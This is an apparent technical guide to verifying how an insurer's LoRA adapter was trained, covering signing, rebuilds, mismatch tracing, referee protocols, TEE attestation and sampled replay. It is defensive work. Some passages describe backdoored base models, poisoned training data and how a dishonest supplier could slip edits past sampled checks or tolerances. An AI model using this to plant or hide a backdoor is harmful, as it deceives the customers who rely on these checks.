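A signature on the manifest covers `build_record.json`, but the tool doesn't interpret the file's contents. An in-toto statement can explicitly link the adapter to how it was trained, with the adapter's hash as the subject and a description of its training as the claim. Software can then read these statements and automatically apply rules, such as rejecting any adapter trained on an unapproved dataset.

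CoSAI bases its recommendations on the *claimant model*, which ties every claim to the identity of whoever makes it. CoSAI distinguishes three types of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, for example that the adapter scored 94% on the insurer's acceptance test. The customer first decides whose claims to believe and then checks the signatures. If a claim turns out to be false, the customer knows who made it and can stop trusting them.

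This gives the supplier a reason to be honest, but somebody still has to detect false claims. A rebuild can expose a false provenance claim. The insurer could also sign its own claim that it repeated the training and got the same hash, and anyone who trusts the insurer could rely on that claim.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has a standard format for provenance claims, along with levels that describe how far to trust them. CoSAI has its own maturity levels for model signing.

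| Level | What it promises |
|---|---|
| SLSA Build 1 | A provenance record exists, but it may be incomplete and is easy to forge |
| SLSA Build 2 | A hosted build platform produced and signed the record |
| SLSA Build 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps |
| CoSAI 1 | A signature ties the model's files to their signer |
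| CoSAI 2 | Linked signatures connect the model to the models and data it depends on |
| CoSAI 3 | Signed, structured claims describe how the model was made and its properties, and software checks them against policy |

None of these levels requires a rebuild, although a rebuild by independent parties is one way to meet SLSA's requirements. Even at Build level 3, the list of inputs only has to be as complete as the platform can reasonably make it. A training script on a level 3 platform could download fifty undeclared letters, and the signed provenance might omit them, but a rebuild from the declared inputs would expose them.

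The higher SLSA levels are also hard to reach for adapters. Google argues that training needs no special extension of SLSA, but it recommends existing build platforms such as GitHub Actions only for training that doesn't need specialised chips. For an H100 run, the supplier may have to set up its own platform. The supplier would then be vouching for its own build, so the insurer would have less reason to trust the record than if it came from an unrelated cloud company.

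For now, an OMS signature file holds only one statement, so a provenance claim needs a second file. Maruseac expects version 2 to combine these files, because a model that goes through many steps could otherwise have dozens of them. The first proposal was to put each signed claim on its own line of a single file, but he points out that someone could delete a line. The insurer should therefore list the claims it expects and reject a delivery that is missing any of them.

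### Tying the adapter to one base model

An adapter's configuration may identify its base model only by name. The file `base_model.json` adds the exact revision and the hashes:

```
{
  "name": "example/base-8b",
  "revision": "…",
  "files": {
    "config.json": "sha256:…",
    "model-00001-of-00004.safetensors": "sha256:…",
    "model-00002-of-00004.safetensors": "sha256:…",
    "model-00003-of-00004.safetensors": "sha256:…",
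    "model-00004-of-00004.safetensors": "sha256:…",
    "tokenizer.json": "sha256:…"
  }
}
```

If only a name identifies the base model, the model can change when its publisher uploads a new version, or when an attacker takes over the publisher's account and uploads weights with a backdoor. The name can also mislead people from the start. Maruseac notes that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models but only one belongs to Meta, and that security researchers set up some of the others to show how little a name proves. In all these cases, the adapter's signature still verifies because the files it covers haven't changed.

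The hashes prevent this only if something compares them with the base model's files. PEFT doesn't read `base_model.json`, so the server needs its own check when it loads the adapter.

A single root hash for the whole base model would be shorter, but its value depends on how the tool calculates it. For speed, the tool can split large files into 1 GB pieces, hash each piece, and hash the list of results, which gives a different value from hashing the whole file at once. Two people with identical copies of a 16 GB model can therefore get different root hashes, so anyone who records one should also record the method and which files it covers.

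If the publisher signed the base model, the supplier can verify that signature before training and include it in the delivery. The insurer could then follow the signatures from its adapter back to the base model's publisher, the arrangement CoSAI describes at its second level.

### How signing can fail

Someone who steals a plain signing key can sign adapters until the insurer stops trusting that key. The insurer then has to work out which earlier signatures are genuine, but a plain signature contains no reliable date. If the insurer has already rebuilt an adapter and matched it to its build record, that match still holds after the theft.

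A key can also be weak enough to guess, so an attacker doesn't need to steal it. *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) describes eight website certificates from the Indian certificate authority eMudhra whose secret keys were numbers between 4 and 237. A normal key of that type is one of about 10¹¹⁵ possible numbers.

Sigstore's short-lived keys leave less to steal, but an attacker can still sign with a stolen login token, though this should work only briefly. In November 2026, the security company Chainguard found a way to make it work indefinitely, which it describes in *No, not RSA-2048*. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key under which one fixed signature is valid for every message. Sigstore's verifiers can use a timestamp as evidence that a signature was made before the certificate expired. An attacker could therefore get a certificate for the degenerate key, have the fixed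 signature timestamped, and attach the timestamped signature to a new adapter a year later. Sigstore's developers released fixes the day Chainguard reported the flaw. The `model-signing` tool relies on Sigstore's Python library, so the insurer has to keep that library up to date as well.

Signature schemes may weaken over an adapter's lifetime. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have found flaws in widely used cryptography, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed*. The flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, but Sigstore's default signature isn't one of them, so a supplier should be prepared to re-sign old adapters with a newer scheme. If the signatures are detached, re-signing doesn't affect earlier rebuild results.

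If an attacker controls the build server that trains and signs the adapter, the server will put a valid signature on a bad adapter. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which prompted the creation of Sigstore, attackers inserted code while the company was building its software, and the company signed the result. If the insurer rebuilt the adapter on its own machine, the rebuilt adapter would differ from the signed one, unless the attacker had also tampered with the container or code that the insurer reuses.

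The weights are also vulnerable between training and signing. Because an insider could change them before publication, CoSAI advises signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing.

If the signature covers only the weights, anyone with access to the folder can change α or the chat template. Signing the whole folder prevents this, but two features of the tool can weaken this protection. The `--ignore_unsigned_files` option accepts files in the folder that aren't in the manifest, so an attacker could add one. The supplier can also exclude files when signing, in which case the signature lists them and the verifier can skip them automatically. The insurer should check that `adapter_config.json` isn't on that list.

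**Accepting any valid signer.** Anybody with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature. A script that checks only for validity, or accepts any identity containing the supplier's name, will accept an impostor's adapter. Requiring an exact identity is safer, but someone else can sometimes take over that identity. npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, lets projects publish from a named GitHub repository without a stored password. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name could publish to more than 1,500 packages. GitHub says it has shipped fixes. If the supplier closes down or changes its domain, the insurer should stop accepting its old identity for new deliveries.

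**Version rollback.** Suppose version 1 of the adapter sometimes quoted the wrong excess, and the supplier fixed this in version 2. Someone could put version 1 back on the server without forging anything, because its signature is still valid and its log entry is still there. A rebuild wouldn't detect the rollback either, since version 1 matches its own build record.

To prevent this, the verifier has to know which version is current. The supplier can put a version number in a signed file, as in `serving.json`, and the insurer can refuse anything lower than the highest number it has accepted. The Update Framework, which Sigstore uses to distribute its own verification keys, does this and adds an expiry date, so that an attacker can't hide a new version forever by blocking updates. With one supplier and a few adapters, the insurer could keep the hash of the approved version and reject everything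 else.

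## Running the rebuild and tracing a mismatch

The insurer now has a signed folder, the build record inside it, and its own copy of the 16,000 letters. To repeat the training, it also needs the supplier's code and container, and an H100. It should also ask for a list of hashes of the training state (the adapter's weights and the optimizer's averages), taken before the first step and after each of the 1,000 steps. Without this list, if the rebuilt adapter doesn't match the signed one, the insurer can't tell at which step the two runs first differed.

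The list is 32 kilobytes, and the supplier can make it quickly. Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model in about 15 seconds on an Apple M3. The adapter's training state is about a thousandth of that size, so at the same speed all 1,001 hashes would take about 13 seconds.

### The procedure

1. **Verify the signature.** The insurer also checks that the signed build record contains the data root and the seed that the two companies agreed before training.
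2. **Fetch and hash every input**, including the base model, tokenizer, letters, code and container.
3. **Recreate the environment.** This means the same GPU model and driver, the container with the right digest, and the determinism settings from the record. The insurer then disconnects the machine from the network.
4. **Run a short test.** The insurer tokenizes the letters, creates the adapter's starting values and trains for 20 steps, which takes about a minute. It compares the hashes from each stage with the supplier's.
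5. **Run all 1,000 steps** in a fresh process.
6. **Compare the hashes.** Training produces two of the five signed files, the weights and their configuration. The insurer copies the other three from the delivery, having checked their contents, and runs the verification command on the rebuilt folder.
7. **Publish a signed result**, whether or not the adapters match.

Hashing every input can catch faults that don't show up when the files are loaded. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, required it and found a fault in a widely mirrored copy of Pythia-2.8B, a public model with saved checkpoints. Files labelled as one version of the model held the weights of another, but they loaded normally and their sizes didn't reveal the error.

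The rebuild should run offline because the supplier wrote the training script. A dishonest script could skip the training and download the finished adapter, and the hashes would still match. Even offline, it could copy the weights from a file hidden in the container. Somebody therefore has to read the script, and preferably rebuild the container from its list of packages. Running a few training steps with a different seed is a quick extra test, since a script that only copies weights would probably produce the same weights again.

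The short test can prevent a wasted run. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, trained a LoRA adapter on clinical questions with two independently written sets of training software. Both gave the same loss for the untrained model, 3.672389. Tran and Dang consider comparing this loss the useful check that takes the least work, followed by comparing the tokens for a handful of records. The most damaging of the 17 faults they found was in the tokens. Their own software had used a generic chat layout instead of the base model's, which changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. The insurer would catch this fault by hashing the tokens, before using any GPU time.

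The signed result could be as short as this:

```
adapter         SHA-256 of the signed manifest …
build record    SHA-256 …
rebuilt by      audits@auditor.example, 4 December 2026
hardware        1 NVIDIA H100 80 GB, driver …
result          match
step hashes     Merkle root of 1,001 hashes …
```

The last line makes it harder to claim a match without rerunning the training. The adapter's final hash is in the delivery, so anyone could copy it into a result. To prevent this, the supplier can hand over only the hashes for the first 20 steps and the Merkle root of the whole list, then release the rest once the rebuilder has signed its own list. A rebuilder who never ran the training could get the later hashes only from the supplier.

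### Who should do the rebuild

| Who rebuilds | What they need besides the signed folder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | Code, container, an H100 | Outsiders have to take its word |
| An auditor | The same, and the letters | Somebody else sees personal data |
| An auditor at the supplier's premises | The letters and access to a machine | The supplier controls the machine |
| Several independent rebuilders | The same as an auditor, for each of them | Many copies of the letters |

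The rebuild doesn't require the supplier's signing key. If the insurer only wants to satisfy itself, it should do the rebuild itself. An auditor makes more sense if the supplier won't show its code to customers, or if a court or regulator may later want evidence from a third party.

Free-software projects have the most experience with using several rebuilders. *Reproducible Builds Verification Format*, a proposed common format for reporting results, describes rebuilders as following the original build process as closely as necessary and recommends that they publish signed results. Reproducible Builds' *Sharing certifications* mentions a plan in Debian, a Linux distribution, to let multiple developers upload signatures confirming that they reproduced a build. It relates the plan to proposals for a transparency log, where users could look up a program before installing it.

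Using several rebuilders works well for programs because anyone may download the source code, and it would work equally well for an adapter trained on public data. But when the training data is 16,000 claims letters, each extra rebuilder is another place from which policyholders' details can leak, so it is probably best to have one auditor do the rebuild on the insurer's own machine.

### What a rebuild costs

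The following is an estimate, not a measurement. For each token, every parameter of the base model takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward, and in another of each when the error signal passes back. (Training the base model itself would take two more operations per parameter, to compute gradients for its weights.) The example adapter therefore needs about

4 × 8 billion parameters × 32.8 million tokens ≈ 10¹⁸ operations

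An H100 can do about 990 trillion bfloat16 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the training takes about 45 minutes. The 40% is the least certain figure, and at 25% the training would take about 70 minutes. If the script saves memory by repeating each layer's forward calculation during the backward pass, the amount of computation increases by half.

Deterministic settings add somewhere between nothing and 30%. At the low end, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, found that determinism changed the time per step by less than 0.01% in ByteDance's training. Reproducibility across different hardware costs much more, if slowdowns measured on other training jobs also apply here:

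| How the supplier trained | Measured slowdown | Estimated time for the example |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, deterministic | none to 30% | 45 to 60 minutes on an H100 |
| RepOps, int8 | 6.8× | 5 hours on an H100 |
| RepOps, bfloat16 | 12.2× | 9 hours on an H100 |
| RepOps, float32 | 2.3× | 3.5 days on an A100 |

Even without RepOps, the float32 run would take about 37 hours at 40% of peak speed, because an A100's peak speed in float32 is about a fiftieth of the H100's in bfloat16.

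If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the deterministic rebuild costs $2 or $3 in GPU time and the nine-hour version about $27. An engineer's time will cost more than either, especially for the first adapter from a new supplier.

### Finding the step where the runs part

If the final hashes differ and the insurer has complete lists of step hashes from both runs, it can read down the lists to the first difference. Without complete lists, each comparison may require someone to load a checkpoint or repeat some training, so the insurer uses *bisection* to keep the number of comparisons small. It compares the states halfway through the run. If they match, the runs diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The insurer then repeats the comparison at the midpoint of that half, and continues narrowing the range in this way.

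If the runs first differ after step 612, the comparisons go like this:

| Step | 500 | 750 | 625 | 562 | 593 | 609 | 617 | 613 | 611 | 612 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same state? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 steps because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The search always ends at a step where both runs began in the same state but finished in different states.

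If each side has saved only one checkpoint per 100 steps, it can repeat the 100 steps in question, saving every tenth state, and then repeat ten of those steps, hashing the state after each. These 110 steps take about five minutes. Arun and colleagues calculate that a company repeats less than 6% of its training with 20 checkpoints at each level, and about 1% with 100. Storing those checkpoints takes hundreds of gigabytes or several terabytes, respectively, for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. For the example adapter, it takes 1.6 GB or 8.2 GB, even with the optimizer's averages included.

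### Finding the operation

A single training step still contains thousands of operations. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ByteDance uses to find the first operation that gives different bits in two runs. The tool first runs a few steps to find operations that both versions of the program share, such as a matrix product or a normalization. It then adds a small routine before and after each one to compute short fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. Finally, it pairs the fingerprints from the two runs, allowing for operations that ran in a slightly different order, and reports the first pair that differs.

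Engineers used OpGuard on 20 faults that they hadn't been able to trace by simpler means. In one, somebody hadn't turned on a deterministic setting. Finding this took three days by hand and about five minutes with OpGuard. In another, engineers spent five days on a run whose loss had changed by only 0.00001 at the first differing step. OpGuard led them to a PyTorch routine that had contained the bug for seven years.

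Exact comparison was important to these results. When Zhou and colleagues removed the determinism settings and ignored differences below 0.001, the tool located only 7 of the 20 faults exactly. When engineers first apply the tool to a new model, it typically also reports between two and ten harmless differences, many of them in padding that the program never uses. Its fingerprints are meant for finding mistakes, so two companies that distrust each other should use SHA-256 instead.

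### Symptoms and likely causes

The place where two runs first differ often suggests the cause:

| First difference | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Step 0, in the adapter's weights | Another seed, or another library's starting values for A |
| Step 0, in the loss on the first batch | Wrong base model, faulty loading, different tokens or chat template |
| At the first update | Different loss mask, batch split or optimizer settings; a non-deterministic backward pass |
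| At a later step | Different order of letters, an undeclared letter, a shifted dropout pattern, a rare GPU fault |
| Just after a resume | Step counter, learning-rate schedule, data position or optimizer averages not restored |
| In the saved weights, though all step hashes match | Different rounding when saving, a faulty conversion, an edit after training |
| Only in file metadata | Timestamps, a folder path, the order of entries |
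| Only in the last bits, from the first step | Another GPU model, driver or library version |

The size of the difference is useful only at the step where it first appears, because even a last-bit difference can grow large by step 1,000. The optimizer's averages belong in the hash because some common learning-rate schedules start at exactly zero. With such a schedule, the first update leaves the weights unchanged, so a difference in the gradients shows up only in the averages.

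Many of these causes produce no error message. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three training frameworks with five recent models at Amazon and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In one, the loading code had swapped the rows and columns of some square matrices. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss still fell and the run passed its stability checks. In another, the optimizer lost its step count after a resume, and the loss drifted by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.

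Wen and colleagues also suggest two tests that a rebuilder can use. Before loading a model, they fill every parameter with an invalid value, so that any parameter the loader skips is easy to spot. They also train for one step at a learning rate of zero and export the result, which should equal the original model. An adapter's exported weights should equal their starting values.

A fault that both runs share won't cause a mismatch. If the insurer uses the supplier's container, it will load the same scrambled matrices and get the same bad adapter. These faults cause mismatches when one side has a newer version that fixes them, or resumes a run that the other side completed without stopping.

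### What a mismatch says about the supplier

Most mismatches are probably honest mistakes, at least while verifiable training is new. RustRepo's *Independent verification of binary packages*, which describes the automatic Linux package rebuilder rebuilderd, similarly warns that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from a non-deterministic build than from an attack. According to Reproducible Builds' *Project Updates* (2025), Arch Linux had run rebuilders for five years and reported 88.5% of its software as reproducible. It would be unreasonable to suspect sabotage in the remaining 11.5%.

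A defective GPU can also change the result without raising an error. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 such GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that the usual stress tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. Repeating the work that had exposed the defect gave a wrong result every time on some GPUs, and as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions on others. Such faults are rare. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, which would average about one in every 2.6 million 45-minute runs. But someone who rents a defective GPU may get wrong results repeatedly.

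The remedy is to repeat the disputed steps on another GPU of the same model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a much larger-scale version in which engineers repeat a run with the same data and look for the machine whose checkpoint differs from the rest. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, hash checks meant to detect faulty hardware also exposed bugs in the training software.

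The insurer should therefore first run the rebuild twice itself. If the two results differ, its setup isn't deterministic and the comparison with the supplier's adapter means little. If they agree, the supplier should repeat the training from the build record. If the supplier can't reproduce its own adapter, it has at least kept a bad record, and the insurer should treat the adapter as unverified until someone finds the cause.

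If the runs agree up to step 611, and the supplier's batch at step 612 contains a letter that isn't in the agreed set, a different driver version can't explain the mismatch. If every step hash matches but the signed weights differ from the last training state by more than rounding, somebody changed the weights after training. A supplier could invent a list of hashes to hide this, but a false list must differ from the true computation at some step, and anyone who repeats that step can detect the difference.

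### Settling a dispute with a referee

Suppose each company gets the same result every time it repeats its run, but the two companies' results differ and neither accepts the other's. An auditor could repeat the whole training, but Arun and colleagues designed Verde for a referee with far less computing power. Verde works in two phases.

In the first phase, both companies send the referee hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee narrows the disagreement to one training step, much as in the search above. In the second, each company repeats that step and records every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update, in a fixed order. Each entry contains the operation's type and settings, the operations it is connected to, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The companies send hashes of their entries, and the referee asks both to reveal the first entry whose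 hashes differ.

The checkpoint's hash in the first phase is the Merkle root of all the entries, so a company cannot send one set of hashes to locate the step and make up another to explain it.

The referee's decision depends on what differs within the entry:

- **The operation, its settings or its connections.** One company may have scaled the adapter by α/√r instead of α/r. The referee compares the entry with the agreed model and doesn't need to calculate anything.
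- **The numbers going in.** If they come from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks both companies for a Merkle proof, which only the honest one can give. If they come from an earlier operation, both companies have already agreed on its output, so the referee looks there. It checks letters against the agreed data.
- **Only the numbers coming out.** The referee runs this one operation and sees who is right.

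Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If that is too much, the referee can split a large matrix product into smaller ones that each need only tens of megabytes of memory. Because two companies each train the model, the process takes at least twice as much computation as training it once. Arun and colleagues put the total, including RepOps, at less than ten times as much. Their published timings cover hashing and RepOps, but not a complete dispute.

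If at least one company is honest, the referee accepts its result. If both are dishonest and submit the same adapter, no dispute arises. If both are dishonest and submit different adapters, the referee exposes one company and accepts the other's false result. The insurer can rely on the procedure because it knows it ran its own rebuild honestly, but an outsider has to trust that at least one of the two companies did.

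The referee and both companies must also get the same bits from the same operation. In the example, the referee needs brief access to an H100, unless the supplier used RepOps from the beginning. Emulating the H100 on an ordinary processor is far too slow for a whole rebuild, but it might be practical for a single operation. At the speed measured for *Hawkeye*, one query-matrix product for a group of four letters would take about a minute and a half. The emulator would also have to split up the sum the same way NVIDIA's library does.

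Losing a dispute doesn't prove bad intent either. A company with a defective GPU would lose in the same way as one that cheated.

### A published case: the Bonsai-27B adapter

In July 2026, Hugging Face user ApacheOne published the *Bonsai-27B packed-Q1 native LoRA training release*, which contains many of the parts a rebuild needs. The base model is PrismML's Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B. Its language weights come in 1-bit and three-value versions, and the adapter uses the 1-bit version, a 3.8 GB file. Training left these weights unchanged and never expanded the whole model to a larger format.

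The adapter corrects three matrices at rank 4. Each needs 4 × (rows + columns) trained values:

| Matrix | Shape | Trained values |
|---|---|---|
| State-space matrix, block 0 | 48 × 5,120 | 20,672 |
| Attention key matrix, block 11 | 1,024 × 5,120 | 24,576 |
| Feed-forward matrix, block 0 | 5,120 × 17,408 | 90,112 |
| Total | | 135,360 |

The total matches the published figure. At four bytes each, the values take up 528.75 KiB of the 529.5 KiB adapter file, leaving 0.75 KiB for the header.

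The release identifies the base model by its repository, exact revision, size in bytes and SHA-256 hash. It includes the training data, the changes to the training program and the exact version they apply to, the adapter before and after training, and several checkpoints with their hashes. Someone repeating the run could therefore compare the starting values first.

In the most relevant test, ApacheOne resumed training from a saved state in separate branches, which produced byte-identical checkpoints and adapters. The saved state also covers interruptions partway through an update, when the program has processed some of the examples but has not yet changed the weights. Resuming is worth testing because Wen and colleagues found five silent faults in how training frameworks do it.

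But the release doesn't report a second complete training run, a rebuild by anyone else, or a test on a second type of GPU. It describes its Linux build as specific to one environment. Its "clean reproducibility build" means that the training program compiles from a fresh copy of the source code. Its four reproduction commands install the required packages, download the base model, build the program and verify the release, but none of them appears to repeat the training. The page lists hashes but no signature, so someone who took over the account could replace both the files and the hashes.

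ApacheOne calls the training a tiny proof run, and the run raised validation loss by about 0.00001. At the reported speed of 0.56 updates per minute, 1,000 steps would take about 30 hours. An outsider could still attempt the missing test by training from the published starting adapter and comparing the result with the published hash. They would first have to find out which GPU ApacheOne used, because the release page gives the peak GPU memory but not the GPU model.

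## Checking the training when the customer cannot rebuild it

The insurer could get everything needed for a rebuild, but many customers can't. The owner of a proprietary model such as GPT or Gemini trains and runs the adapter on its own servers, so the customer never receives a file to hash. In other cases the base model is public, but the supplier has added licensed or personal data that it isn't allowed to pass on.

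An auditor working on the supplier's premises can avoid both problems, if the supplier allows the audit and the customer trusts the auditor's findings. The alternatives replace the auditor with hardware, mathematics or statistics, and they differ considerably in what they prove.

| Method | What a pass shows | Who can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in attested hardware | Known software made this adapter from known inputs | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker | Suitable hardware |
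| Replaying a sample of the run in protected hardware | The sampled parts are nearly correct | The customer, on the supplier's machine | About 15% more training time, terabytes of storage |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the training | A fixed-point version of the training is correct | Anyone with the proof | Weeks of GPU time |
| Proof that the change stays within a limit | The model changed no more than agreed | Anyone with the proof | Minutes of GPU time |
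| Planted test phrases | The service learned from the customer's data | The customer | A few extra training examples |
| Saved checkpoints, partly replayed | The replayed updates are nearly correct | Someone with the weights and data | Storage |

### Training inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that runs code its operator cannot read or alter. Through remote attestation, the processor uses a key that its maker vouches for to sign a statement about which software is running in the TEE. If the supplier trains the adapter there, the statement can include hashes of the code, the base model, the data and the finished adapter. The customer then learns that this code made this adapter from those inputs, without seeing any of them.

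In the simplest designs, the record builds up as the machine starts. Each piece of software hashes the next one before launching it, and the chip mixes that hash into a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a program that starts later can't erase the record of one that started earlier.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security built AICert, a demonstration of this for fine-tuning. It relies on the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. AICert measures the firmware and system files at startup, then ties the training procedure and data to the resulting weights. This kind of chip records what was loaded at startup but does not protect memory afterwards, so an operator with enough access might still interfere with a run. AICert also worked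 only with public data and only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it.

The certificate identifies the training data, which may itself contain a backdoor. According to the announcement, a verifier can use the certificate to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, but the announcement's list of problems that the project had yet to address is more accurate, because it includes poisoned data.

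A customer who accepts an attestation trusts the chip's maker to have designed the protection well and kept its keys safe. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that only a handful of companies make such hardware, which is awkward for a treaty between states. This should matter less to an insurer, because its ordinary rebuild already depends on NVIDIA's chips and closed libraries. Somebody still has to read the training script, as with a rebuild, because the hardware will attest to a dishonest script too.

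The usual practical objection to training inside a TEE is limited memory. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model entirely inside a TEE on an Intel processor, and it took 211 seconds instead of 7. Their platform allowed 16 GB of protected memory, which the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model alone would fill. But some recent GPUs, including the H100, also have a protected mode, and the example adapter needs only one GPU.

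That suggests a fairly simple arrangement for an adapter of this size. The supplier loads its secret base model and data into a protected H100 and runs the ordinary deterministic rebuild there, and the hardware signs a statement of whether the hashes match. The customer gets an exact comparison without seeing the supplier's model or data. The two companies should test this first, because the protected mode may require a different driver from the original run, which can change the rebuilt adapter's bits.

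### Replaying a sample of the run

Jin and colleagues published AFTUNE in March 2026 for models too big to train inside a TEE. The supplier trains on ordinary GPUs and keeps enough evidence for a TEE to repeat small pieces of the run later to check it.

AFTUNE divides the training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a group of the model's layers over a group of training steps, for instance four layers by eight steps. For the example adapter, with 32 layers and 1,000 steps, this gives 8 × 125 = 1,000 blocks. The supplier saves the numbers passing forward (activations) and the error signal passing back (gradients) at every edge between groups of layers, and the weights and the optimizer's state at every edge between groups of steps. These saved values determine everything inside a block, so a TEE can repeat one block without the rest of the model.

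A check then goes as follows:

1. Before signing any contract, the supplier publishes a hash of its base model.
2. During training, it hashes the edge values and sends the hashes to the customer. The GPU hashes many pieces of each tensor in parallel, and the processor then hashes the list of results.
3. Once the supplier has sent all the hashes, the customer chooses which blocks to check.
4. A TEE on the supplier's machine loads the edge values for a chosen block and compares them with the hashes.
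5. It repeats the block's forward pass, backward pass and weight updates, and compares the results with the recorded ones.
6. The customer receives a pass or a fail, and never sees the weights.

The supplier's own hashes are useful because the blocks share edges. The activations entering one block are those leaving the block before it, and its starting weights are the ones that the previous group of steps produced. These links lead back to the published base model and the customer's own data, neither of which the supplier can change afterwards. If the supplier invents any of the numbers, the results of at least one block must fail to follow from its inputs.

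The customer finds that block only by checking it. The blocks around it will pass, because they start from the invented numbers and process them correctly.

Jin and colleagues measured the following costs for every 2,048 training examples:

| Model and training | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, all weights | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 29.8 s |
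| Qwen3-14B, all weights | 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 77.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B, all weights | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122.1 s |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 4 layers × 8 steps | 13% | 151 GB | 41.1 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 4 layers × 8 steps | 16% | 115 GB | 34.2 s |

The runs that trained all weights used an optimizer that keeps no running averages. On Llama-3.1-8B, switching to AdamW raised the extra time from 21% to 33%, because the supplier also has to save and hash AdamW's running averages. The LoRA runs used rank 64 and adapted the query and value matrices.

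LoRA saves less storage than one might expect. It shrinks the trained weights to almost nothing, but the activations and gradients are as large as in full fine-tuning. For the example adapter, there are nine edges between groups of layers, and each token has 4,096 activations and as many gradients at every edge. At two bytes per number, that comes to

9 × 4,096 × 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 147 kB per token

or about 4.8 terabytes for 32.8 million tokens. Ten complete checkpoints of the same run take up less than a gigabyte. The supplier has to keep all of this until the customer has finished checking.

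AFTUNE can also save the weights less often and recalculate them when the customer asks for a block. This option requires deterministic training, because the recalculated weights must match their hashes exactly. For LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced storage only from 117.5 to 114.8 GB, so a supplier of adapters may as well save the weights at every edge and avoid the requirement.

### How many blocks to check

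If a run has N blocks, the supplier has falsified k of them, and the customer checks n at random, the chance of missing every false block is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them false and 10 checked, this is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

so a check of 1% of the blocks catches the supplier about 65% of the time. If only one block is false, the same check catches it 1% of the time.

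| False blocks out of 1,000 | 10 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

How well this works depends on how the supplier cheats. A supplier who stops at step 600 has to invent the remaining 400 blocks, and ten random checks will catch that more than 99% of the time. The checks take about six minutes at the speed measured for LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, and longer if the insurer's letters are longer than the texts in that test.

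Fifty undeclared letters are much harder to find. Eight steps use 128 letters, so all fifty fit into one group of steps. Only the block where the text enters the model would be false, because the later layers process the wrong letters correctly. Ten random checks would have a 1% chance of finding that block. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend that customers worried about poisoned data concentrate on the blocks that take in text. Checking all 125 of these blocks in the example would take at least 71 minutes, but it would establish whether undeclared letters were used.

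An edit to a few layers of the adapter at a single step is even harder to catch, because the customer has no reason to check one place over another. In the paper's calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, a customer who checks half of all blocks has a 50% chance of detecting a change to 10% of the weights at one step.

Jin and colleagues argue that sampling deters cheating even when it would probably miss it, because the supplier doesn't know which blocks the customer will choose and a single failed check would destroy its reputation. I find this convincing for a company that wants to save GPU time across hundreds of jobs, but less so for a rogue employee who needs to plant only one backdoor and cares little about the company's reputation. A customer worried about such an employee should check every block. For the example adapter, this would take a single TEE at least nine and a half hours, though several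 can share the work.

The customer should also wait until training has finished before checking it. Otherwise, the supplier can watch when the TEE runs and learn something about which blocks the customer prefers to check.

### What the tolerance gives up

The TEE in AFTUNE's tests runs on an Intel processor, which rounds differently from the GPU that did the training. Its results can't match bit for bit, so AFTUNE accepts a block if the relative error is small enough:

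‖recalculated − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖ ≤ τ

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squares of the matrix's values. Using a tolerance again requires a judgement about how much difference is acceptable, which exact matching avoids. Suppose a matrix has 65,536 values, each about 0.01 in size, and the tolerance is 0.1%. The matrix has a norm of about 2.56, so the difference between it and the recorded version may have a norm of up to about 0.00256. Within that limit, a supplier could change every value by 0.1% or a single value by about a quarter.

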